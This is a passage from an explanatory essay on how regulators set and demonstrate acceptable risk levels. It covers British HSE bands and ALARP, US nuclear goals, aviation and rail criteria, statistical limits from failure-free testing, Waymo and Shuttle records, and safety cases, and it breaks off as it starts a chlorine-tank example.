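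People do not always approve of the risks they put up with, so better data would not have fixed the method. A family may live beside a smelter because it cannot afford to move. Many people who smoked in the 1950s did not know what cigarettes were doing to their lungs. If we treat the resulting deaths as evidence of what society finds acceptable, we mistake poverty and ignorance for consent. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked members of a civic organisation in Oregon and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies. The respondents considered many of the existing risks too high.

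Survey respondents can say that cars should be safer without having to pay for a safer one. A driver who refuses to pay for a safer car arguably gives more honest evidence. But behaviour is only good evidence when people know the risk and can afford an alternative, and Starr's statistics could not distinguish those cases from the rest. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control affects which risks people accept. Regulators have kept that idea but not Starr's factor of 1,000.

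### The British bands

Britain's best-known limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for safety at work. It developed them for nuclear power stations, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends them to other industries. They divide risks into three bands according to a person's chance of being killed in a year:

| Band | Workers | Members of the public |
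|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million |

The upper limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider ..." is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. HSE says its approach to the top band is based on equity, meaning that nobody should have to bear so high a risk for the benefit of others. Costs and benefits matter more in the lower two bands.

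Both limits are based partly on risks that people already accept. HSE justifies 1 in a million by comparing it with the ordinary risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. It adds that people readily use gas and electricity and travel by air, which carry risks of at least 1 in a million. The limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers is much less reassuring, because someone who faced that risk for 40 years would have about a 4 per cent chance of dying from it.

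Hardly any British workers face a risk of death above the upper limit set by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 390,000 in services. HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite", partly because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. Most of the protection therefore comes from the duty to reduce risks that are already below the limit.

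A low average risk can also hide a serious problem. During the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is within the broadly acceptable band. But some of the victims were tenants, often young, whose landlords had avoided paying for a simple safety check. HSE still took enforcement action against such landlords. It treats the bands as guidelines and says that public concern can override a low average.

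HSE uses much lower figures when a council asks whether it may allow new houses near a chemical plant. It generally advises against them if the risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year. A family that already lives there may face a risk ten times as high before HSE calls it unacceptable. Comparing the alternatives, as Fischhoff and colleagues recommended, explains the difference. Refusing permission for new houses costs much less than protecting or moving an existing street, though the family that already lives there may not find that a good reason.

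### Per person, per plant or per accident

The British limits apply to one person's chance of dying in a year and do not directly limit how often a plant may have an accident. Writers sometimes misquote the nuclear limits as limits per plant-year, which changes their meaning. If a plant has a serious accident once in 10,000 years on average, and such an accident has a 1 in 20 chance of killing the neighbour most at risk, her yearly risk is 1 in 200,000, one-twentieth of the public limit. But if she lives near three plants that each expose her to a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, her total risk is about 1 in 6,700, which is above the limit.

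The same mistake can happen inside a single plant. Nicholls, a British risk consultant, points out that the published figures are maximums for all hazards together, so an analyst who studies one type of accident needs a smaller target. Suppose a worker could die in any of 20 ways, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. Each risk is a tenth of the limit for workers, but together they come to about 1 in 500, twice the limit.

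### Accidents that kill many people

Individual risk can be very low even if an accident at a plant could kill a whole town. To cover this, regulators use FN curves, which plot the number of deaths, N, against the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the plant's curve has to stay below it.

HSE fixes one point on such a line. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year at a single industrial site. HSE took this limit from a judgement about Canvey Island, a town on the Thames surrounded by oil and gas installations. After Parliament had discussed the danger there and the operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. They had to weigh the cost of closing existing installations, yet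 their judgement became a standard for sites elsewhere. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a football stadium.

Analysts have to extend the line to other numbers of deaths. The simplest way is to keep F × N constant, so that an accident twice as deadly must be half as frequent. The limit for 100 deaths is then 1 in 10,000 a year, which is exactly the risk at the imaginary Plant A in the first section. Plant B, which has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing one person, is on the same line because this rule treats the two risks as equally bad.

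As a guide for hazardous sites, the Netherlands has used a steeper line, on which an accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times rarer. Its guide value for 100 deaths is 1 in 10 million a year, and Plant A's risk would be 1,000 times that. British nuclear sites also face a tougher standard than Canvey Island did. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which took over HSE's nuclear work, sets an upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that would kill 100 people or more.

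The total risk allowed also depends on how HSE defines a site. HSE counts all of a company's units at one location as a single activity, so the company cannot divide its plant into ten parts and claim a separate allowance for each. But two companies on opposite sides of a town could each use a full allowance, exposing the town to twice the frequency that HSE calls intolerable from either one alone.

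### American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. It wanted nuclear power to add no significant risk to the lives of people near a plant, and it defined "significant" numerically. For the average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. At the death rates the NRC used, these goals came to about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer.

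These goals guide the agency, and an individual plant does not break the law by missing them. They also apply to the average risk across everyone in the area, whereas HSE considers a hypothetical person who is particularly exposed. The average can meet the goal even if the risk to people living next to the plant does not.

Because the NRC defined its goals as a share of other risks, the goals loosen when those risks rise. In 2022 about 227,000 Americans died in accidents, a large share of them from drug overdoses. That is roughly 68 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with the 50 that the NRC assumed. Taken literally, the goals would now allow reactors to kill about a third more of the people living near them. Nobody has proposed building reactors to that standard, but the example shows that a limit based on precedent can move for reasons unrelated to the technology, in this case the opioid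 crisis.

Deaths beyond the plant's boundary are hard to calculate, so the NRC usually works with a simpler benchmark, a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious damage to the reactor core per reactor-year. This may be one source of the confusion over units, because the British figure of 1 in 10,000 refers to a person's death and the American one to a damaged core, which may kill nobody. Three Mile Island's core partly melted, and no one is known to have died as a result. A country with 94 reactors that just met the American benchmark could expect about one damaged core per century.

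### Airliners and trains

American and European regulators require any failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. They also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause such a disaster, even if the manufacturer calculates that the part is extraordinarily reliable.

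Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from past accident records, which suggested about one serious accident in every million flight hours, with about a tenth of these due to faults in the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set an overall limit of one such accident in ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them. The European guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. A modern airliner with far more software than its predecessors could have several hundred such failures. Each could meet the one-in-a-billion standard while their combined risk exceeded the overall limit.

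The budget would be hard to defend today. If the world's airliners flew 100 million hours in a year, a budget of one system-caused disaster per ten million hours would allow ten that year. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents from all causes in 2024. Airliners therefore do much better than the budget requires, as British employers do with the number set for them.

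European railway engineers have a rule that sets no numerical limit on risk. The French version, known as GAMAB from the words for "globally at least as good", requires a new transport system to carry no more overall risk than a comparable existing one. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it alongside ALARP. "Globally" means that designers may accept more danger in one part of the system if they remove at least as much from another. For example, a driverless metro might be worse at noticing a person on the track, but this could be acceptable if platform doors kept people off the track.

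GAMAB, the rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, is practical because engineers can apply it without arguing about what a life is worth. It also prevents standards from slipping, since each new system becomes the comparison for the next. But if the old system was unsafe, the rule allows the new one to be equally unsafe. Someone also has to decide which measure of risk to hold constant. If a new signalling system lets twice as many trains carry twice as many passengers, and the risk per journey stays the same, each passenger is as safe as before but twice as many people can be expected to die. The rule can't be applied to a technology with no predecessor.

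The criteria measure such different things that nobody can rank them by the size of their numbers:

| Criterion | What it limits | Level |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for the public | One person's chance of death in a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| British limit for major accidents | Yearly chance that one site kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 |
| American goal for prompt deaths near reactors | Average yearly chance of death within a mile | about 1 in 2 million |
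| American benchmark for reactor cores | Chance of core damage per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Airliner standard | Chance of each catastrophic failure per flight hour | about 1 in a billion |
| GAMAB | Overall risk of a new transport system | no worse than a comparable old one |

Someone who flies 50 hours a year on airliners that use up the whole safety budget has a yearly risk of about 5 in a million from system failures. This exceeds the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, even though the airliner standard looks a thousand times stricter.

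### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must keep risks below the upper limit and also reduce them as low as reasonably practicable. The meaning of that phrase comes mainly from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner named Edwards died when the side of an underground road in a coal mine collapsed, and his widow sued the Board. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether the Board could reasonably have made the road secure.

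Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". As HSE explains in its guidance to inspectors, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may refuse a measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them. The owner must therefore take a measure even if the money, time and trouble slightly outweigh the risk.

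HSE adds several rules to stop employers from biasing the comparison of costs and risks. An employer cannot use its finances as an excuse, since a struggling firm could then expose its workers to more danger than a rich one. It must subtract any savings that the measure brings from the measure's cost. If several options pass the test, it must choose the one that leaves the lowest risk, even if another is much cheaper and almost as good. It must also count any risk that the measure transfers to other people. For example, scaffold fans made of boards protect pedestrians from falling tools, but scaffolders have to climb up to install them. If this would put the scaffolders at greater risk than the fans remove from the pedestrians, the employer should not use the fans.

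Most employers never do a formal analysis of risk. HSE expects them to follow established good practice, which amounts to professional judgements that others have already made. Formal analysis is for cases that good practice does not cover, and even in those cases HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole argument. An employer cannot use formal analysis to avoid a precaution that the rest of the industry takes.

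Suppose that 100 people live near a plant, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. For £2 million, the owner could halve that chance for the 30 years that the plant will run. The saving is 1 in 20,000 per person per year:

- Expected deaths prevented: 100 × 0.00005 × 30 = 0.15
- Value at £2 million a life: 0.15 × £2 million = £0.3 million
- Cost divided by benefit: £2 million ÷ £0.3 million = 6.7

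The figure of £2 million a life is the sum of what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not a price for permission to kill someone. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. HSE's published figure for 2003 was about £1.34 million.

Whether 6.7 is a gross disproportion depends on how high the risk is and who bears it. Neither the courts nor HSE has ever fixed a number, but according to HSE's advice on cost-benefit analysis, nuclear inspectors use a rule of thumb. They start from a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for members of the public at low risk and 10 for members of the public at high risk. The neighbours in this example are at the upper limit for the public, so the factor should be close to 10. The owner would have to spend up to about £3 million, and therefore has to buy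 the £2 million measure.

If the 100 people were workers, the same risk would be a tenth of their limit. With a factor of 3, the owner would have to spend only £0.9 million and could refuse the measure, but an inspector might not accept the refusal. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, and that a narrower margin is not compelling evidence against a measure unless the owner used the most cautious figures. The margin here is only 6.7 ÷ 3, or about 2.2. If the accident were three times as likely as the owner calculated, the owner would have to adopt the measure.

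An owner can also change the answer by discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits further in the future. The measure brings benefits worth £10,000 a year. HSE allows a discount rate of no more than 1.5 per cent on safety benefits, and at that rate 30 years of them are worth about £240,000 today, which raises the ratio to 8.3. At 3.5 per cent, HSE's rate for costs, they would be worth about £184,000. The ratio would then be 10.9, which would let the owner refuse to protect the neighbours even though nothing about the plant had changed.

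The calculation so far excludes non-fatal injuries. In HSE's worked example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and deaths account for 72 per cent of the total benefit of preventing it. If the same proportion held here, the benefit would be about £0.42 million and the ratio would fall to 4.8.

That example also shows how little a company may have to spend to prevent a rare disaster. HSE puts the chance of the explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year. Over the plant's 25-year life, eliminating that risk entirely has an expected benefit of £9,283. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend about £93,000, which is less than £5,000 for each person the explosion would kill. That amount is reasonable only if the estimated chance of an explosion is right.

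Gross disproportion makes owners spend more than the best estimate justifies, which partly makes up for errors in such estimates. A moral argument also supports it, since the owner, unlike the neighbours, profits from the plant. Its critics object, as Elvik did to Vision Zero, that the money could save more lives elsewhere. In the example, the owner spends about £13 million for each expected death prevented.

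The objection is weak when applied to private firms, because an owner who avoids spending £2 million on a safety measure will probably not give the money to a hospital. It is much stronger if the government runs the plant or if customers pay for the measure in their electricity bills.

### The nuclear reforms of 2025 and 2026

Several governments want many more reactors, and some of their advisers blame safety rules for the cost. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. He told it to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. He also told it to reconsider the rule that doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the radiation version of ALARP, and to consider fixed limits instead. In January 2026 the energy secretary,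 Chris Wright, moved to drop ALARA from his department's own directives, which cover the national laboratories and some new test reactors.

The order did not itself replace the safety goals of 1986, but ALARA affects workers every day. The American limit for a worker is 50 millisieverts a year. On the linear model, radiation causes about 5 fatal cancers for every 100 sieverts of total dose to a population, so a worker who received the full 50 millisieverts would have a 1 in 400 chance of a fatal cancer from each year's work. This is two and a half times HSE's upper limit. American nuclear workers actually receive far less than the legal maximum, partly because of ALARA.

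Supporters of the change say that nobody has clearly shown harm from very small doses, and that operators spend heavily to avoid amounts of radiation that people receive naturally. Residents of Colorado, for instance, get more natural radiation than residents of Florida but do not have noticeably more cancer. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because on the linear model an extra 2 millisieverts a year for 70 years would add only about 0.7 percentage points to a person's ordinary risk of fatal cancer, which is around 20 per cent. A modest difference in smoking between the two states would hide an increase that small.

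Studies of nuclear workers give better evidence. David Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States, and found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose. They saw no sign that the effect disappeared at low doses. In 2021, the NRC had already rejected petitions to abandon the linear model.

Doubt about the linear model does not by itself justify dropping ALARA. Suppose a regulator thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that small doses do any harm. The expected benefit of avoiding them is half what the linear model gives, so some precautions that passed a cost-benefit test will now fail it, but the cheap ones will still pass. A fixed dose limit would not require even the cheap ones for a worker whose dose was already below it.

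The British reformers criticised excessive caution in applying the rules. A government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reported in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power stations. It complained that regulators and companies kept adding measures against risks that were already very small, and it wanted safety spending to be more proportionate. The government accepted its recommendations in principle.

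A government can greatly change the effective standard in this way without changing the limit of 1 in 10,000. If inspectors treated any cost above the benefit as disproportionate, the most that the owner in the worked example could be required to spend would fall from £3 million to £0.3 million.

The best argument for the reforms is that people without nuclear power may use something more dangerous. On most estimates, coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for each unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution. A safety measure that delays a reactor by a year may therefore cause more deaths than it prevents if a coal plant runs in the meantime. ALARP is poorly suited to this because the owner weighs each measure against its cost, and nobody has to count the deaths from coal. In Britain, which closed its last coal power station in 2024, the replacement would usually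 be gas or wind, so the argument is weaker.

The argument against the reformers starts from HSE's remark that the limits rarely constrain anyone in practice. If the upper limit for workers had been the only rule at the turn of the century, British construction firms could have let the risk of death grow twentyfold without breaking it. Reformers can answer that they want to end only wasteful precautions and keep the useful ones. To do that, they would have to say how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, which neither the courts nor HSE has done since 1949.

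## Showing that the remaining risk is below that level

Once a regulator has set a limit, somebody has to show that the technology meets it. If the harm is common, they can count how often it happens. A large city has thousands of traffic injuries a year, so it can measure its injury rate fairly precisely. But most safety limits concern much rarer events. The chlorine tank could easily go fifty years without a serious leak whether the yearly chance of one was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, so the neighbours could not tell from its clean record which figure was right.

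### The rule of three

A clean record is still worth something, and there is a simple way to work out how much. Suppose that a device has completed *n* trials without failing, and that each trial carries the same unknown chance *p* of failure, whatever happened in the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, such a run would be very unlikely. The analyst therefore looks for the value of *p* at which the run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

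- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- Taking logarithms, *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. If a valve at a waterworks has closed correctly all 300 times it was tried, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 100. A valve that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of closing correctly every time.

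The rule does not show that the valve has a 95 per cent chance of having a failure rate below 1 in 100. To calculate that probability, the engineer must also state what she believed about the valve before the tests, as a Bayesian would. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the rule's kind of confidence and the Bayesian kind have radically different meanings, although people base decisions on both. The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use, so three hundred tests in summer may reveal little about a valve that sticks in frost.

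To demonstrate the airliner standard of one in a billion per flight hour by testing, a manufacturer would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single unit. A thousand units running at once would still need 342 years. If one of them failed during the test, the limit would rise from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the test would have to run more than 50% longer.

### What driverless cars have shown

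Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Traffic accidents in the United States were killing 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require enough driving to record about 96 deaths, which is 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them.

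Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has now driven almost exactly the distance in question. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Those miles included a fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans*, from the Arizona news site tucson.com, reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

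Waymo compares its cars with human drivers regardless of fault, so that death counts even though few people would blame the Waymo car for it. The human death rate also includes crashes in which the driver was blameless. With that one death, the 95 per cent upper limit on Waymo's death rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human average that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo would need roughly 435 million miles in total, with no other deaths, to get below that average.

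The evidence on injuries is much better because injuries are more common. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That comes to about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Waymo also reports 95 per cent, or 55, fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, which implies about 3 instead of 58. A count that small could be partly due to good luck. With average luck the cars might have had as many as nine, which is still about 85 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had.

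Waymo produced these figures itself, and they depend on its estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed. That estimate starts from police reports and applies a correction of 32 per cent to injury crashes because people do not report them all. Without the correction, Waymo would still have roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own study of about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. In Austin, however, the Waymo cars crashed slightly more often than people did.

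Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) collects several criticisms. One is that the human average includes old cars without automatic emergency braking, so Waymo's advantage may come mainly from having that feature. This matters for judging whether the software drives better than a person would in the same car, but it matters less to a city council that wants to know whether robotaxis will hurt fewer people than the traffic they replace. The institute's president, David Harkey, raises a more practical concern, that the present system of collecting crash data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

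Waymo can therefore claim with good evidence that its cars injure fewer people on the city streets where they have driven. It cannot yet claim the same about deaths, and its record is weaker evidence about other kinds of road. In May 2026 it paused its motorway service to fix the way its cars handled construction sites. New software raises a similar doubt, because miles driven by an old version are evidence about a new one only if the changes made nothing worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, in which a company starts with little exposure and expands as safe miles accumulate. This limits the harm while the evidence is weak, but the first passengers still ride before anyone has shown that the risk is below the accepted level.

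### Why software is hard to prove reliable

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, examined whether any statistical method could avoid such long tests for software that controls an aircraft. For a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, they calculated that even 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure.

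Removing bugs, measuring how quickly the program improves, and extrapolating would still require impractically long testing. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers had removed the first bug and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after they had removed the sixth. At that pace, it would meet the requirement once they had removed 23 bugs. But each bug is harder to find than the last, and Butler and Finelli calculated that the program would have to run for about 340,000 years before the twenty-third appeared.

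Another idea comes from hardware, where engineers install spare parts in case one breaks. For software, three teams write separate versions of a program, and the computer uses the majority answer. If each version is wrong on one input in a million, and their errors are independent, two will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the chance of failure is about 1 in 100 million per hour. But if the three versions always went wrong on the same inputs, the chance would be about 1 in 280 per hour.

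John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers working separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem. Testing also cannot show that a given set of versions is independent enough. In an example from Butler and Finelli, joint failures happen 1,000 times more often than independence predicts, yet a hundred-year test would probably find none.

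*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failing, she should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours. After a thousand hours without failure, she should therefore have very little confidence that it will run for another billion. A much stronger claim is justified only if she had strong grounds for trusting the program before she watched it run.

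A company's good record with earlier projects is only weak evidence that its next one will succeed. Under similar assumptions, a company that has succeeded in all *n* of its projects has a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding again. Few companies have built eight ultra-reliable systems in a row, and even that record would give the ninth only a 90 per cent chance. Littlewood and Strigini accept that an analyst can combine such evidence with test results, but they found that the combination still fell well short of showing a risk as low as one in a billion.

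Some engineers have read Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper as setting a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on how low a failure probability anyone can claim for software. They rejected that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Computers can now simulate far more testing than was possible in 1990, but an analyst who relies on such simulations must ask whether they resemble real use and whether a failure would be detected. Requirements have also become stricter. The software that would shut down a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than its counterpart at the older Sizewell B.

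Aviation authorities have dealt with the problem by asking software developers to follow prescribed good practice, without proof that the practice achieves the required level of safety. Littlewood and Strigini object that nobody has collected much evidence about how well the practices work. They would prefer authorities to set a less demanding requirement for some systems in their early years, and to treat the decision to use them openly as a decision about acceptable risk. This seems right. A government that allows new software to fly on limited evidence may be making a sensible choice, but it has accepted a risk and should not say that engineers have shown the risk to be one in a billion.

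### How airliners meet the target anyway

Airliners have an excellent safety record, but Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that regulators' calculations don't explain it. Officially, regulators judge a new airliner by testing its parts and multiplying the results together. Downer, who studies technology and its regulators at the University of Bristol, argues that this could not justify a figure of one in a billion, because the tests never match real flying closely enough. For example, engineers fire dead birds into a running engine, but they still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast.

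In practice, Downer says, regulators rely on the record of earlier aircraft, which are so similar to a new airliner that their millions of flights are good evidence about it. Manufacturers adopted computerised flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. They also study accidents in great detail and learn from them. Two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 because metal cracked at the corners of their square windows, which is why airliners now have rounded ones. Such lessons remain useful only while the design stays much the same.

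Downer uses Concorde to show what happens when manufacturers abandon the familiar design. Concorde had a good reputation for safety until one crashed near Paris in July 2000. But only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in total, so a single crash gave Concorde a much worse crash rate than ordinary airliners.

This example is weaker than he suggests, because Concorde flew too little for anyone to know how safe it was, either before or after the crash. With one crash in 50,000 flights, the true crash rate could plausibly have been anywhere between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 2 million, and 1 in 2 million would have been respectable for an airliner of its time.

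An old design's safety record can also mislead people about a new version if they don't correctly identify what has changed. Boeing's 737 MAX was a revision of a 1960s aircraft, but it had new software that could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the fleet had made only about half a million flights.

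### The reactor record

Downer thinks that reactors have neither of aviation's advantages. The world had about 400 of them in 2011, in many designs, and builders adapt even similar ones to local conditions. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts said that those plants were too different from others for the accidents to show that the others were unsafe. Downer replies that if so, accident-free years at some plants cannot show that others are safe. Nuclear regulators must therefore rely on tests and models, which aviation regulators claim to do but don't.

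A reactor analyst could answer that regulators ask much less of reactors than of airliners. Only 30,000 reactor-years without core damage would be needed to support the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the world's power reactors have run for about 20,000. The analyst also has plenty of data on pumps, valves and near misses, and can use it to find the weakest points in a plant even if the total risk is uncertain. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 singled out small leaks and human error, which together damaged a reactor at Three Mile Island four years later.

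This defends the method well but the totals less convincingly. By March 2011 the world's reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years, and at the benchmark rate one or two cores should have melted. Five had melted, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 2,900 reactor-years, close to the 1 in 3,000 that Downer quotes from the physicist M. V. Ramana. Other researchers put the rate between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 3,600, depending on which accidents they count.

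The three Fukushima reactors melted because the same tsunami hit them all, so it may be fairer to count three accidents than five. A fleet that just met the benchmark would have had about an 18 per cent chance of at least three accidents, which is too high to rule out that the real fleet met it. American reactors alone have had one melted core in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. That is consistent with any rate from about one in 900 reactor-years to one in 90,000, so the American record can't show whether those reactors meet the benchmark.

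Downer's argument is strongest against the claims made for the newest reactors, some of which have a calculated chance of core damage below one in a million a year. Showing this from operating experience would take 3 million reactor-years without core damage, or 7,500 years for a fleet of 400. At Fukushima, the designers' calculations failed because they made mistaken assumptions about the size of tsunamis and the independence of the backup generators, which more data on pump failures would not have corrected.

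### When the argument may be wrong

The tiny risk an expert calculates is conditional on the calculation being sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the calculated risk is suspect if the chance of a flaw in the calculation is much larger than that risk. The walker's doubt about the villagers had this effect at the jungle bridge, but the effect is much larger when the claimed risk is tiny.

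Suppose engineers claim a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is wrong, and the risk is 1 per cent if it is. The possibility of error adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times what they claimed. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total, so the engineers would do better to have someone check their argument for mistakes.

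Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as a test case because some people feared it might create something that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so the figure cannot be a reasonable estimate of the whole risk.

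This does not mean that the collider was dangerous. The calculation above depends almost entirely on the two guesses, and the second is easy to exaggerate. Even if the argument fails, the risk may be lower than 1 per cent, because there may be other reasons to think it is low. For example, cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying them. If the engineers in the example had a second argument that kept the risk below one in a million even when the first was wrong, the total would be about two in a billion.

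Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls such second arguments "backup claims" and shows their value with a hypothetical example. In it, 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of no more than 1 in 10 million per flight, but the other 10 per cent have a risk of 1 in 100. A passenger who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If the manufacturer could show that even a bad model has a risk of no more than 1 in 10,000 per flight, the passenger's risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000.

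Safe flights then reduce the doubt. A model with a risk of 1 in 100 per flight has almost no chance of completing 1,000 flights safely, so 1,000 safe flights would practically rule out a risk that high. A model with a risk of 1 in 10,000 would have about a 90 per cent chance of doing the same, so ruling out that risk takes tens of thousands of safe flights. Early flights are therefore much stronger evidence than later ones, but the people on board them also take the largest risk.

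### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost the Shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a Shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. Engineers tended to say about 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Officials had argued that the chance of success was necessarily close to 1 because the Shuttle carried people, and Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

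The *Challenger* accident happened on the Shuttle's twenty-fifth flight. By the rule of three, the 24 successful flights before it showed only that the risk was probably below 1 in 8. They were compatible with both estimates and with much higher risks.

NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. If the managers had been right about the risk, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles over those flights would have been about one in a million. Using the engineers' figure, it was about 39 per cent. NASA's own analysts later estimated that the risk fell from about 1 in 10 on the earliest flights to about 1 in 90 by the end, so even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. The later analysts knew about both accidents, which made the most important failures much easier to find.

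### How a safety case works

Because no single kind of evidence is enough for rare failures, many regulators ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began to require one for every offshore oil platform after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The platform's operator must write the safety case, since it knows the equipment best, and the regulator then examines it. Nuclear operators and railways also write safety cases, and some AI developers have started to use the method.

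A safety case for the chlorine tank might claim that gas will reach the houses no more than once in 10,000 years, as long as the waterworks maintains its equipment. The author would divide this into smaller claims and give evidence for each:

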